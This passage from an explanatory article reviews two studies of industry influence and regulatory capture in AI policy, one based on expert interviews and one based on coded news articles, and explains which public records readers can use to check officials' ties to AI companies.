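Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American government, universities or civil society, and four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not invite anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

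| Type of influence | What it means | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 of 17 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research that policymakers rely on | 10 of 17 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what policymakers learn | 9 of 17 |

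Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but the majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the danger Sacks emphasises. One of them said AI developers were not seeking that advantage because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer applies to companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the expert might answer differently today.

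The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI policy. Some expected it to grow once Congress passed AI laws, because companies would want to hire the staff who wrote them. Two independently mentioned Cédric O. The study describes him as a critic of the technology industry who later lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from requirements. Their agreement adds little evidence about his motive, since both may have read the same news coverage.

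In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles using their own list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political contributions to officials owning shares in the companies they regulate. They found 249 instances. Two people coded each article separately. At first, their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then settled their disagreements through discussion.

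The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 at random from a collection experts had assembled while studying capture, and found the other 75 by searching for Reuters reports published around international AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the articles from the experts' collection and 5% of the Reuters reports. Lobbying appeared in 40% and 3%, respectively. Someone who read only the articles from the experts' collection would think both were far more common in news about AI policy.

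Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, officials owned a stake in a company while in office. The researchers call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

Neither study measures the motives of individuals. Wei and colleagues asked experts about the behaviour of an industry, and those experts could not have observed officials' reasons directly. Birhane and colleagues coded what journalists had reported. Suppose one official sincerely believes that AI laws slow innovation, while another repeats the claim to please a future employer. If newspapers quoted both in the same words, the coders would have to classify them the same way.

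The two studies also did not track officials' positions before and after job talks, or compare them with those of similar officials who stayed in government, as a difference-in-differences design would. They are more useful for identifying possible kinds of influence than for deciding whether one of them affected a particular person.

### Records a reader can check

Public records are enough to apply some of the six tests, especially those about timing and who gains from a proposal. The table covers the most useful ones.

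| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Job disclosures | When a senator reported negotiating for a private job | Most House members' reports, talks about government posts, and hopes of a job |
| Lobbying reports | Who paid a registered lobbyist, how much, and on which subjects | Advice behind the scenes, and often whether the client supported or opposed a bill |
| British appointment letters | An official's past dealings with an employer, and the conditions on the job | The salary, the work the person actually did, and whether they kept to the conditions |
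| Election filings | How much a super PAC spent, when, and on which candidate | The original donors behind some nonprofits, and any private understanding |
| Bill text and amendments | Who would gain powers, money or exemptions | Who suggested each clause, and why |

Readers can learn more by combining records. Hashim found a company filing in Utah that named three directors of Innovation Council Action, the group with the planned scorecard that Sacks backs, and two of them were senior executives at Craft. A lobbying record showed that the group's director of government affairs had recently registered as a lobbyist.

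A spokesperson for Craft said that the firm was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that employees could join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing cannot show whether Sacks had any part in choosing the directors. Records can also show that a group's influence has been exaggerated. Innovation Council Action had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim reported that its super PAC closed without raising or spending any money.

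Comparing British appointment letters can reveal patterns that a single letter would not. Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also took a job at Anthropic. The advisory committee on such appointments, ACOBA, told him not to engage directly with the government on the company's behalf, although officials could still contact him. His letter and Sunak's together show that Anthropic hired two people from the top of the same government, which a reader might want to know when either of them discusses AI policy.

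The letters can be hard to find and slow to appear. ACOBA sent its advice on another former Downing Street adviser, Franck Petitgas, in October 2025, but the letter came out only after the committee had closed, and on a different body's website, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*. The commission, which now advises on some of these jobs, says the rules aim to avoid "reasonable concerns" that the hope of a reward might influence an official. Readers can therefore learn from a letter whether the reviewers thought a concern was reasonable, but not whether the hope of a job influenced the official.
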